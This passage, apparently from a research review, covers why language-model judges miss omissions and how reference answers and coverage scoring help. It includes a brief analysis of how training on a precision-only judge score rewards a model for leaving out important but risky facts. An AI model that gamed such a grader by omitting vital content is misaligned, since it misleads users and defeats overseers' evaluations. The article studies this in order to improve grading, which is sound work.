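# Reference answers as a defense against omission neglect in model grading

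## What is omission neglect, and why does it matter when a model grades answers?

Omission neglect is failing to notice that relevant information is missing and judging as if the available information were complete. Consumer psychologists named it while studying how shoppers read product descriptions. It has since become a practical concern for developers who use one language model to grade another's answers. The grader can find every sentence of an answer true and give it a high mark even though it lacks what the reader most needed.

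Suppose a tenant who is about to sign a lease asks a model to summarize it. Six points in the lease matter: the rent, the deposit, the length of the term, who pays for repairs, a penalty for leaving early, and a 20% rent rise on renewal. The summary covers the first four correctly but leaves out the penalty and the rent rise. Every sentence in the summary is true, but the tenant signs the lease wrongly believing that leaving early costs nothing and that the rent will stay the same on renewal.

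A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. In *reference-guided grading*, the judge compares the answer under review with a *reference answer*, usually one that an expert has written or checked. For the lease, the reference might be a lawyer's own six-line summary. An *omission* is needed content that the answer leaves out, and a *commission* is wrong content that it adds or alters.

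If the summary had listed the deposit as one month's rent when the lease requires two, that would be an error of commission, and the judge could check that sentence against the lease. The missing penalty leaves no sentence to check, so the judge has to start from something other than the summary to find it. In principle the lease itself is enough, but a lease runs to many pages and a good summary leaves out most of what they contain, so the judge must still work out which omissions matter.

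### Omission neglect in people

The human evidence comes largely from one group of researchers. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) start from a puzzling result in their own earlier work. People who knew little or only a moderate amount about cameras had rated a camera about as highly, and about as confidently, from a short list of good features as from a long one, even though they cared about the missing features. This was puzzling because less evidence should have produced a more lukewarm rating.

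The proposed explanation is that a description determines which features people think about. Most people have no fixed list of what matters in a camera or a car, only a loose sense that many things do. They then give too much weight to the features described and little or none to those left out.

One of their experiments tests this directly. Eighty-three psychology students read a transcript of a fictional radio program that promoted cars from a local dealer. All of them read about Brand A, a compact car priced under $12,000 and described by three good features, such as a strong engine or a good repair record. 46 of the students read only about Brand A. The other 37 also read about Brand B, a car in the same price range with six good features, none of which the Brand A description mentioned. The students then listed the attributes they thought most important in judging a car and rated Brand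 A on two scales from −4 to +4, which the researchers averaged.

Students who saw Brand A alone rated it 1.29, while those who saw the same description of it beside the fuller one rated it 0.66. When listing important attributes, students who had read only about Brand A favored its three features over the six it lacked, but the comparison group showed no such preference. The difference in ratings was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for this preference, which fits their account.

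The evidence is moderate. The difference in ratings was only just statistically significant, and the students' confidence in their ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. Brand B also looked like the better car, so some of the drop could come simply from the contrast with it, as the researchers concede.

The students may have been acting reasonably. In ordinary conversation people expect a speaker to mention whatever matters, so they can take silence to mean that there is nothing to report. The tenant probably assumes that a summary would mention a 20% rise. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues accept that this expectation plays a part but doubt that it explains everything, because it should influence experts as much as novices. In another of their experiments, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle and then listed the features that matter most in a bicycle. On average, they named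 2.25 of the features they had just read about and 1.23 of the four that a different group had read about. The students who did best on a test of bicycle knowledge showed no reliable preference for the features they had read about, though there were only 18 of them.

### What makes people notice

Expertise, then, seems to help, and so does a fuller description to compare with. Thinking about the criteria helps too. In a third experiment by the same group, 98 business students read about three good features of a car. Before rating the car they divided 100 percentage points of importance among the items on a list. One group's list held only the three features from the description, plus a line for "all other attributes"; the other group's list held nine features plus the same line. With the short list, students gave the three described features 80.8% of the weight. With the long list they gave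 them 34.7%. Ratings of the car averaged 1.65 after the short list and 0.31 after the long one. (The published sentence prints these two means in the opposite order, but the paper's description of the result and its discussion both have the long list lowering the ratings.)

The students in the short-list group had a line on the page for everything the description left out and could have put most of their points there, but they did not. A general reminder that other considerations exist helped them much less than seeing those considerations named helped the other group.

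Frame of mind also has some effect on whether people notice omissions. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people detect omissions more often when they think concretely than when they think abstractly. Experiments in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) suggest that a good mood also helps, at least when the decision is important.

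People who notice that information is missing can still judge badly. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) argue in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that people often fill such a gap with a guess, which then makes them feel informed. A tenant might notice that the summary doesn't mention early departure, for example, and assume the usual month's notice.

People can also overcorrect. In *The Effects of Omitting-Then-Revealing Product Attribute Information*, Wright, Clarkson and Kardes (2015) showed 220 participants a vacation package and either included three facts from the start or revealed them after a first rating. Intentions to buy shifted far more when the facts came late, rising if they were good and falling if they were bad. Part of that gap comes from the design, because participants who had seen everything at the start had nothing new to react to when the researchers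 asked how much their intentions had changed. But their first ratings hardly depended on whether the three facts were good or bad, which suggests that the same facts weighed less when presented with six others.

A reference answer combines several of these aids. Like the fuller description of Brand B, it gives the judge a second text that covers points the first leaves out. The match is closer than in the car experiment, because the reference responds to the same question as the answer, while Brand B was a rival product. The reference also works as a list of criteria, written by someone who did not base them on the answer being graded. If an expert wrote it, the judge can use the expert's checklist without being an expert. When the reference includes the penalty clause, the judge can see both that the answer omits something and what it omits, and does not have to guess.

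These findings apply to model judges only by analogy. The participants were mostly students rating products they had no plan to buy, and the explanations for their errors rely on human memory and attention. A language model's training data include many leases, so a judge might consider more criteria for a lease than the students did for a car. It might also miss omissions for reasons that don't apply to people. Only tests on model judges can show how often they miss omissions.

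### Why ignoring silence rewards selection

So far, no one has had a motive for leaving gaps in the descriptions. Economists use models of disclosure to study cases where someone does. A *sender* has evidence that it can reveal or withhold but cannot fake, and a *receiver* acts on what it sees. The sender wants the receiver to think well of it, whatever the truth.

A sender gains nothing by withholding information if the receiver reasons strictly. Sah and Read illustrate this in *Mind The (Information) Gap* with a student who reports grades of A, A and B and withholds a fourth. An employer reasons that the student would have shown an A. With an A ruled out, a student with a B would also show it, to avoid being mistaken for someone with a lower grade. The same reasoning rules out a C and then a D, so the missing grade must be an F. Economists call this unraveling. It gives every sender except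 the worst a reason to disclose, but only if the receiver treats silence as bad news.

Real receivers judge missing information much less harshly. In one of Sah and Read's experiments, people looked at the profile of a doctor in a region where patients rate their doctors on five qualities. When the trustworthiness rating was missing, participants were about as likely to choose the doctor as when they saw a middling rating of 75 out of 100. It made no detectable difference whether the row was absent or blank. The researchers then added a note that the doctor had refused to provide the rating, and participants put their likelihood of choosing that doctor at about 49 out of 100. A doctor who showed a rating of 52, one point above the lowest in the region, got about 35. A badly rated doctor therefore did better by withholding the rating, even when participants were told about the refusal.

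Senders anticipate that receivers will neglect omissions. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders in a simple laboratory game disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld varied with what they believed receivers would do, and those beliefs were accurate on average. Many receivers stayed too trusting unless they got repeated feedback. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) reports that some subjects correct fully for information they do not see, while many state exactly the beliefs one would expect if they ignored it completely.

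The lease summary differs a little from the doctor's profile, because no summary can include everything. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with a sender who sees *N* pieces of evidence and can disclose at most *K* of them. In equilibrium, the sender shows the *K* most favorable. When *N* equals *K*, the sender can distort only by leaving slots empty, which the receiver can see. When *N* is much larger, the sender can fill every slot with favorable evidence and still hide a great deal. As *N* grows with *K* fixed, the message eventually carries almost no information, because even a sender in a bad position will have enough favorable evidence to fill the slots. A long lease likewise contains enough true and harmless sentences to fill any summary.

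In the experiment, *K* was 1 or 3, and *N* was equal to *K*, 10 or 50. Most senders behaved much as the theory predicts. Receivers took some account of selection, growing more skeptical as the pool of evidence grew, but their guesses remained too optimistic in every version of the game.

A judge is in the receiver's position when its scores are used to make decisions. Developers use such scores to pick the best of several answers, to compare models, and to supply the reward in training. Suppose a model states the four plain points of a lease correctly 95% of the time, and the penalty and renewal clauses correctly 60% of the time. If the judge in effect scores the share of statements that are true, a summary of only the four plain points averages 0.95 and a complete one about 0.83. Training on that score pushes the model toward leaving out the penalty and renewal clauses. The "favorable" facts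 here are the ones that are safe to state, or perhaps the ones that users like to hear. The model needs no intent to mislead and no beliefs about the judge, because selection on the score produces the omissions that a human sender would choose strategically.

Senders have an incentive to omit unfavorable facts, but they don't always act on it. Farina and colleagues found a minority who consistently declined to show their best evidence when the truth was bad and that evidence would have misled. A model trained for candor may similarly disclose the rent rise unprompted, but a judge that ignores omissions gives it no credit for doing so.

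A judge can't use strict skepticism as a remedy, however well it works in theory. A good summary omits nearly everything in its source, so a judge that assumed the worst about each omission would fail every summary. Farina and colleagues told receivers in their experiment the size of the pool of evidence, *N*, but they point out that outside the laboratory the sender often knows it and the receiver does not. A judge with only the tenant's question and the four-point summary can't tell whether the lease held four important points or six. With a reference answer that lists six, the judge can see how many important points there were and which two clauses the summary left out.

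## How often do judges miss omissions when they have no reference answer?

In tests, judges without a reference answer missed anywhere from almost none to almost all of the incomplete answers, depending on the scoring scale and the prompt. These rates mean little on their own, because the judges that missed few incomplete answers often flagged nearly every answer. A more useful measure is whether judges can tell complete answers from incomplete ones, and for medical answers the best results are only moderately better than chance.

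A judge grading without a reference must work out what the answer should contain, notice what it lacks, and decide whether the gap matters. A simpler test measures only whether the model notices omissions, by giving it the full original text and counting every missing line.

### Finding gaps with the original in view

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models an original text and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked them to list only the missing lines. The texts were poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is short by current standards. A simple program that compares the two texts line by line could solve the task.

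The researchers scored the lists with F1, a measure that reaches 100 only if a model lists every missing line and no others. A model that copied the whole original would catch every missing line but score badly, because most of the lines it listed would not be missing.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score across the three kinds of text, at 71.2, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet close behind at 69.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 42.0, and Mixtral, an older open model, averaged 14.7. Code changes were the hardest, and no model scored above 40 on them.

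Three of the models also did the reverse task, listing lines that the researchers had added to the text. They did far better:

| Model | Poems, added lines | Poems, missing lines | Code, added lines | Code, missing lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.5 | 30.2 | 92.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5 | 32.8 | 86.2 | 29.0 |

The average difference is 56.9 points, but this probably overstates how much harder omissions are to detect than additions. The added lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the prompt told the models to expect lines about Harry Potter characters. A line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem or a block of code even to someone who has never seen the original. Adding other lines by the same poet would have made a fairer comparison, because the models would have had to check the two texts against each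 other in both tasks.

The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long run of missing lines is easier to reproduce, because the model can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that the edited text still contains. If the pattern carries over to grading, an answer missing one vital point would be harder to catch than one missing half of what it needs.

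### Why an absence might be hard to detect

Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer processes each token partly through *attention*, which compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on and takes most of its information from the best matches. An added line has keys, so attention can pick it out. A deleted line leaves no tokens in the edited copy, so it has no keys there for attention to match.

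The deleted line still appears in the original, where the model can attend to it, but the model has difficulty establishing that nothing in the copy corresponds to it. Standard attention weights always add up to one, so a query with no good match still draws information from somewhere, perhaps from a similar line nearby.

To test the idea, the researchers marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. Using ten underscores as the marker also helped, but less.

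These gains fit the attention account but don't establish it. A marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows how many gaps there are and which lines surround them. That information would help a human reader too, so the gains may not come from how transformer attention works. Fu and colleagues present their account as an initial hypothesis, which seems right.

Whatever the mechanism, marking where something is missing is no use for grading because, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a judge does not know where the omission is. Someone would have to notice that the tenant's summary lacks the penalty clause before they could mark where it belongs.

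Letting the models reason at length before answering raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9 to 69.6, but used about 8,000 extra tokens per item. The reasoning was often several times as long as the document, and Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rebuilding the original to find the gaps.

### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and there is little newer evidence on the same test. In June 2026, the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed 14 evaluated models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the lead.

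In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents could reproduce published benchmark results, including those of *AbsenceBench*. On that benchmark, Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences with both sets of prompts they used.

Some of that improvement comes from the procedure. In the first full run, the model often failed to follow instructions on long prompts, and its pooled scores were 58.6 and 71.3 for the two sets of prompts. The researchers then split the work into chunks, checked the output and reran the faulty chunks, which raised the scores to 91.6 and 96.1.

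Code changes remained difficult, but now mainly because of false alarms rather than missed omissions. Claude 4 Sonnet found 93% of the missing lines with a generic prompt and 99.9% with the original study's prompt, but scored only 23.4 and 44.7. Its lists averaged 26 lines with the generic prompt and 13 with the original one, when fewer than four lines were actually missing.

For plain text with the original available, the gap that Fu and colleagues found had largely closed by the time of Claude 4 Sonnet, at least when someone checked the output. The much stronger models of late 2026 can probably match lines at least as well.

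Judging without a reference is harder than the task in *AbsenceBench*, where the model has the original, the surviving lines are word-for-word copies, and every deletion counts. A judge grading the tenant's summary without a reference has none of these advantages and must rely on its own knowledge of leases. Fu and colleagues warn that solving their benchmark would not show that a model handles omissions well in general. In clinical notes, where omissions concern facts rather than exact lines, Fox and colleagues found in August 2026 that judges were still close to chance on omissions, although the same judges were good at catching added or altered content.

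### Judging whether a medical answer is complete

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge could identify chatbot answers that left out something a patient needed. They compared the judge's verdicts with labels derived from clinicians' work.

DeLucia and colleagues' first dataset, MedExpert, has 108 questions on prenatal care and young adults' mental health, each answered by five models. Clinicians had listed the omissions in each answer and rated the harm each could do. The researchers counted an answer as incomplete if it had any omission rated worse than mild, and 34% of the answers did.

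The second dataset was 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which clinicians wrote criteria for each health question. Its labels were less direct, because GPT-4.1 checked a sample answer against the clinicians' criteria, and an answer that met fewer than three quarters of them counted as incomplete. By that standard, 77% of the answers were incomplete.

The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, a medically trained relative of it called OpenBioLLM 70B, and GPT-5 Mini. Each used three kinds of rubric:

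- a three-point scale for whether the answer omits anything of clinical significance
- a five-point scale based on the harm that an omission could do
- a checklist of criteria for the particular question, scored by the share that the answer meets.

The main measure was AUC, the chance that a judge ranks a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, counting ties as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Across all combinations the researchers considered valid, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. GPT-5 Mini got the highest AUC, using the five-point scale on HealthBench. On MedExpert no combination exceeded 0.56, and medical training gave OpenBioLLM no advantage.

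These scores are too low for the judges to save clinicians any work. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to review 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they picked answers at random.

The researchers excluded the checklist judges' much better results on HealthBench, where the judges used the clinicians' own criteria and reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93. GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the labels, so these scores mainly show that different models reach similar verdicts when they check the same list. MedExpert had no such list, so each judge wrote its own criteria after seeing those for similar HealthBench questions. All three judges had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51 on MedExpert.

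The evidence covers only medical questions and three models, the newest from August 2025. A stronger judge may well be better at identifying what a medical answer should contain.

### Catching more omissions without telling answers apart

DeLucia and colleagues also tried *few-shot* versions of the two fixed scales, which added examples of graded answers and an instruction to search for missing information. These prompts raised *recall*, here the share of incomplete answers that a judge flags, in all twelve combinations of model, scale and dataset, by an average of 31 percentage points. But AUC rose by less than 0.02 on average, and it fell in five of the twelve combinations.

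Suppose, for example, that a judge scores ten lease summaries from 1 to 5 and flags any that score below 4. Five are complete, and five leave out the penalty for ending the lease early. The table shows the judge's scores with its first prompt, with a stricter prompt that lowers every score by one point, and with a better prompt that lowers only the scores of the incomplete summaries. The false alarm rate is the share of complete summaries that the judge wrongly flags.

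| Prompt | Incomplete summaries | Complete summaries | Recall | False alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 | 20% | 20% | 0.58 |
| Stricter | 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.58 |
| Better | 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 | 60% | 20% | 0.84 |

There are 25 ways to pair a complete summary with an incomplete one. With the first prompt, the complete summary scores higher in 10 pairs and ties in 9, so AUC is (10 + 4.5) / 25 = 0.58. The stricter prompt triples recall but leaves the order of the summaries unchanged, so AUC stays the same and the judge is no better at separating the two groups. Keeping the first prompt and flagging everything below 5 would have the same effect. The better prompt reaches the same recall with no extra false alarms because it changes the ranking.

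GPT-5 Mini, using its own checklists on MedExpert, is the most extreme real case. It flagged essentially every incomplete answer, but only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, the same as the share in the whole dataset. Its AUC was 0.50.

F1 can make a judge look better than it is when incomplete answers are common. On HealthBench, a rule that flagged every answer as incomplete would get an F1 of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best judge in the valid comparisons got 0.83.

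Moving from the three-point to the five-point scale also raised recall, again with little change in AUC in most cases. The main exception was Llama on HealthBench, whose AUC was 0.53 with the plain three-point scale, 0.63 with the few-shot version of that scale, and 0.65 with the plain five-point scale. Some of this gain may be real improvement, and some may come from having fewer ties, since a judge that gives almost every answer the same score will have an AUC near 0.5 regardless of which omissions it detects.

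A stricter threshold can still be useful when missing an omission does far more harm than a false alarm. But it doesn't help a developer who uses a judge to pick the best of several answers, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change which answer scores highest.

### Different standards, or a failure to notice?

A judge might have a low AUC even if it detects the same omissions as a clinician, because the two could disagree about which ones make an answer incomplete. DeLucia and colleagues lean toward this explanation, concluding that judges and clinicians apply fundamentally different standards of completeness, but their data only partly support it.

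GPT-5 Mini compared the judges' explanations with the clinicians'. When judge and clinician both called an answer incomplete, the judge identified all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns in 24.6% of cases, some of them in 45.2%, and none in 30.2%. In one case, the clinician objected that a chatbot's answer about lifting weights during pregnancy did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead objected that the answer did not say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

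Both objections sound reasonable, which supports the idea of different standards. The judge's false alarms also support it. With every rubric, at least half of them came from gaps that the clinician considered inessential, and with the checklist about four fifths did. Fox and colleagues likewise found that two leading models agreed barely more than chance when they rated the importance of the same clinical details without a rubric.

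In 49% to 77% of the incomplete answers that judges passed, depending on the rubric and prompt, the judge's explanation showed no awareness of the clinician's concern. A judge that never mentions a missing warning appears to have overlooked the omission, rather than noticed it and considered it minor by a different standard.

"Appears" is needed because a judge may not write down everything it considered. The few-shot prompts give some idea of how often that happens, because they told judges to list the omissions before weighing them. On the three-point scale, the share of misses with no sign of awareness fell from 77% to 50%, while the share in which the judge mentioned the omission but played down its severity rose by 27 percentage points. The prompt may have made the judges notice more omissions, or report ones they had previously dismissed without mentioning. Even with an explicit instruction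 to look for omissions, half of the remaining misses showed no sign that the judge was aware of the omission.

These categories also depend on classifications by GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges under study. The researchers gave it a few examples they had labeled themselves, but they report no check of its classifications against human ones. It almost never attributed a miss to the clinician being too demanding, but the researchers had instructed it to use that category sparingly.

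A separate medical study shows that a judge can seem to miss omissions when it is only applying a different standard. In *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), two models graded the harm done by omissions in answers to 60 clinical scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a detailed protocol that checked each critical action, while Gemini 3 Flash used a simpler rubric. Of the 551 answers in which Opus found some omission harm, Gemini found none in 477 (86.6%).

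Gemini seems to have missed nearly every omission, but two physicians who applied the same rubric to 100 answers agreed with it about as closely as they agreed with each other. Gringras attributes much of this to the rubric, which limits the penalty for a refusal if the answer directs the patient to help they can use. The choice of model also mattered, since judges from different developers gave different scores with the same rubric. Both graders had a physician's reference answer but still disagreed widely.

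## How does comparison with a reference answer expose missing content?

With a reference answer, the judge can check whether the answer contains each point in the reference, so it doesn't have to identify the missing points on its own. But the judge has to work through the reference rather than the answer. In the most direct comparison so far, judges that went through the reference point by point identified 75% to 95% of the incomplete answers to one set of questions. The same judges identified only 13% to 56% when they worked through the answer instead, even with the same reference in view. Those incomplete answers were unusually easy to match against the reference, though, and the advantage is less certain for answers that models write in the ordinary way.

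### Why a judge needs a list

A judge can check whether an answer includes any specific item it can name. If someone asks whether the tenant's summary mentions a penalty for leaving early, the judge can search the summary and reply. But if someone asks only whether anything is missing, the judge has to think of a possible omission before it can search for it.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) states this argument formally. In its setup, a reviewer must find the errors in a list that is supposed to contain every acceptable item, such as an answer key. The reviewer can check whether a given item belongs on the list by using an oracle that is always right. But the reviewer can't ask about every item outside the list, and it has no *coverage certificate*, meaning independent information that shows whether the list is complete.

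An item that doesn't belong is easy to expose because it is already on the list. The reviewer asks whether it belongs, and a single "no" is enough to rule it out.

Suppose the tenant's four-point summary may be missing items, and consider two leases it could describe. In the first, only those four points matter. In the second, the penalty and the rent rise matter too. For both leases, the oracle answers yes when the reviewer asks about the four points, and no when the reviewer asks about pets, parking and subletting, which matter in neither. The reviewer can't tell the leases apart until it asks about the penalty or the rent rise. To prove that the summary is complete, it would have to ask about every remaining candidate, although one lucky question could prove the summary incomplete.

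Chen and colleagues qualify this argument. It applies to people as much as to machines, and it concerns certifying that nothing is missing, which is harder than noticing that something is. A judge that knows leases may well think of early departure unprompted. The argument is also weaker when there are few candidates. With a ten-clause lease, a judge could ask about every clause, although a real judge has no oracle and must decide for itself which clauses matter.

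The argument also implies that repeated review won't fix omissions if the reviewer only removes items it can show to be wrong. Each round can make the list more accurate without adding any missing items.

The lawyer's six-point reference lists what the summary should cover, so the grader can answer six yes-or-no questions, one for each point such as the rent, the deposit, or the term, instead of one open question about what is missing. Models seem better suited to these narrower questions, since Chen and colleagues found in experiments on model-written answer keys that models judge a named item far more reliably than they list all the items that belong.

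The reference exposes missing content only if it is complete. If the lawyer who wrote it left out the repair clause, the judge won't check answers for that clause.

### From a reference answer to a score

*Coverage comparison* means splitting the reference into points and checking whether the answer contains each one. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) trace the method to the 2003 question-answering track of TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations of search systems. Human assessors listed the facts that a good answer should contain, marked the vital ones, and checked which ones each answer included. Pradeep and colleagues automated these steps with GPT-4o. They take the points from a pool of retrieved documents instead of a single reference answer, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

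The first step is to split the reference into points small enough for a grader to answer yes or no to each. "The lease has an early-departure penalty and a 20% rent rise" is too large, because a summary might include only half of it. Models do this step fairly well when the reference is good. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) had a model turn expert answers to 224 legal questions into 979 criteria. Legal experts reviewed all of the criteria, revised about 12%, discarded 0.7%, and added 2% to cover details the model had missed.

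The next step is to weight the points. Pradeep and colleagues grade a point "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is good to have. Yu and colleagues similarly separate required from helpful information, but the attorneys who wrote their reference answers made the distinction themselves.

The judge then checks each point for meaning, not wording. A summary that says "you forfeit two months' rent if you move out before June" contains the penalty even if the reference calls it an early termination fee. Many versions allow more than two rulings. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the judge can rule that an answer meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts a requirement. If the requirement is to name the plant species *Daviesia longifolia*, an answer that names *Bossiaea ensata* contradicts it, while an answer that says nothing on the subject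 misses it. A yes-or-no ruling would not distinguish the wrong answer from the omission.

Last, the judge or a simple program combines the rulings. The two basic measures are

coverage = reference points that the answer contains / all reference points

precision = claims in the answer that the reference supports / all claims in the answer

Researchers often call coverage *recall*. A judge's recall is different because it is a share of flawed answers rather than of points.

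If some points matter more than others, each point *i* gets a weight *w*ᵢ, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the answer contains the point and 0 if it does not:

weighted coverage = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Suppose the lawyer's reference for the lease has six points, and the penalty and the rent rise each count three times as much as each of the other four. The weights add up to 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 10. The table shows the scores for the tenant's summary and three alternatives.

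| Summary | Precision | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four plain points | 4/4 | 4/6 | 4/10 |
| The same four, with the wrong deposit | 3/4 | 3/6 | 3/10 |
| Only the penalty and the rent rise | 2/2 | 2/6 | 6/10 |
| All six points | 6/6 | 6/6 | 10/10 |

The tenant's summary and the complete one both have perfect precision, so a judge that measures only precision gives them the same score. Stating the wrong deposit lowers both precision and recall, because it adds a false claim and leaves out the true deposit.

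The weights can reverse the ranking of two summaries. The third summary scores half as much as the tenant's without them, but more than the tenant's with them. Other schemes would give different results. In *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), one of the scores gives vital points a weight of 1 and okay points 0.5, while the main score counts only the vital points. If the lawyer marked the penalty and the rent rise as vital and the rest as okay, the tenant's summary would get 2/4 on the weighted score and 0/2 on the main score.

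Weighting points by importance matters most when a long answer lacks one crucial fact. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each and then remove the most important information from each answer. For questions with a single correct answer, such as the name of Geronimo's tribe, precision hardly changed, from 82.6% to 82.8%. Coverage of all points fell from 27.7% to 19.1%, and coverage of the vital points fell from 52.4% to 27.5%.

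Some of the drop in overall coverage comes from other content the model deleted along with the key fact. In the Geronimo example, it deleted the whole first sentence. The average answer shrank from about 22 claims to 17. The precision result is still striking, because about a quarter of the claims were gone, including the one that answered the question.

For open-ended requests, such as a short biography, coverage of vital points fell less, from 40.9% to 29.9%. GPT-4o had marked almost ten points per request as vital, compared with about three for the single-answer questions, so each point counted for less. Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from, but suggest that they may depend on what users want and on the type of question. For example, a lawyer can say which clauses usually matter to tenants, but a tenant who is certain to stay for the full term has little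 reason to care about the penalty.

### One reference, four ways to use it

The formulas suggest that the judge should split the reference to measure coverage and the answer to measure precision. Many evaluation tools split only the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested how much the choice matters.

Every judge saw a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade, and had to call the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang wrote four prompts, which told the judge to do one of the following:

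- split the answer into claims and check each against the reference
- split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each
- split both texts and do both checks
- split neither, and assess the answer as a whole for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.

The questions came from three existing benchmarks, 200 from each. TruthfulQA has questions that people often answer with a misconception. ASQA has ambiguous questions, with reference answers that cover several readings. QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list, such as the car models a company made.

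Zhang paired each question with two answers. The first was an exact copy of the reference, which a judge should call supported. The second was a wrong answer for TruthfulQA and a partial answer for ASQA and QAMPARI, made from the first half of the benchmark's list of short answers. Everything in a partial answer could be true, so the judge had to notice what was missing.

The judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini Flash Lite. The table shows the share of ASQA's 200 partial answers that each judge correctly labeled partial, and the average number of tokens per call (input plus output) across the three judges' ASQA runs.

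| What the judge splits | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0.555 | 0.16 | 0.125 | 475–570 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.465 | 0.455 | 410–493 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 701–852 |
| The reference | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.745 | 526–631 |

All three judges did best when the reference was split and worst when the answer was split. The weaker judges gained the most. GPT-4.1, for example, went from recognizing about one in six partial answers to almost seven in eight. With full copies included, accuracy with the reference split was 0.975 for Opus, 0.933 for GPT-4.1 and 0.868 for Gemini, which is 12.5 to 21 points higher than with neither text split.

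One ASQA question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. According to the reference, work on the bridge began on July 28, 1923, but work on the arch did not begin until October 26, 1928. The partial answer gives only the first date. When Opus split this answer into claims, it had only one to check, which was true, so it labeled the answer supported. Nothing in that procedure led it to check for the arch date. When Opus split the reference instead, the arch date was one of the claims to look for, and Opus labeled the answer partially supported.

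The prompt for splitting the answer didn't mention completeness, so the judge might not have treated omissions as errors. Zhang tested this with a reworded prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness". On a set of 50 ASQA answers, Opus scored 0.78 with either wording, compared with 0.88 to 0.94 for three prompts that split neither text. Raising the limit on output length didn't close the gap either.

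Splitting the reference was worth the extra tokens on only one of the other two benchmarks. On QAMPARI, judges that split neither text were already almost perfect, with accuracies of 0.993 to 0.998. Splitting the reference did no better overall and used 63% to 69% more tokens. Both texts there are short lists of names, so judges can probably tell easily when half a list is missing. On ASQA, where the missing content was in ordinary prose, splitting the reference raised accuracy considerably and used 28% to 29% more tokens.

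On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradicted the reference, splitting the answer into claims was, for every judge, at least as accurate as splitting neither the answer nor the reference. It was clearly more accurate for two judges, Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Zhang tested with only those two prompts. Checking an answer claim by claim seems to help judges catch wrong content but make them worse at catching omissions. One of the clinical-note judges that Fox and colleagues tested was built to check faithfulness to the source. It scored 0.886 at telling notes with wrong content from matching sound notes, but 0.518 when the flaw was an omission.

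The ASQA result is more surprising because Zhang's prompts had the judge write its verdict before its lists of claims. In about 70% of the outputs from judges that split the reference, the judge wrote only the requested form, so the written checks came too late to inform the verdict. The instruction to look for each reference point may have been enough to change what the judge attended to, or the models may have reasoned in ways the output didn't show. Writing the checks first might work better, but Zhang didn't test that order.

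### Why splitting both texts did worse

Splitting both the reference and the answer should in principle catch omissions and commissions. On ASQA, it did better than splitting neither, but it recognized fewer partial answers than splitting the reference alone and used about a third more tokens. Zhang doesn't establish why, but there are two plausible reasons, and both may apply.

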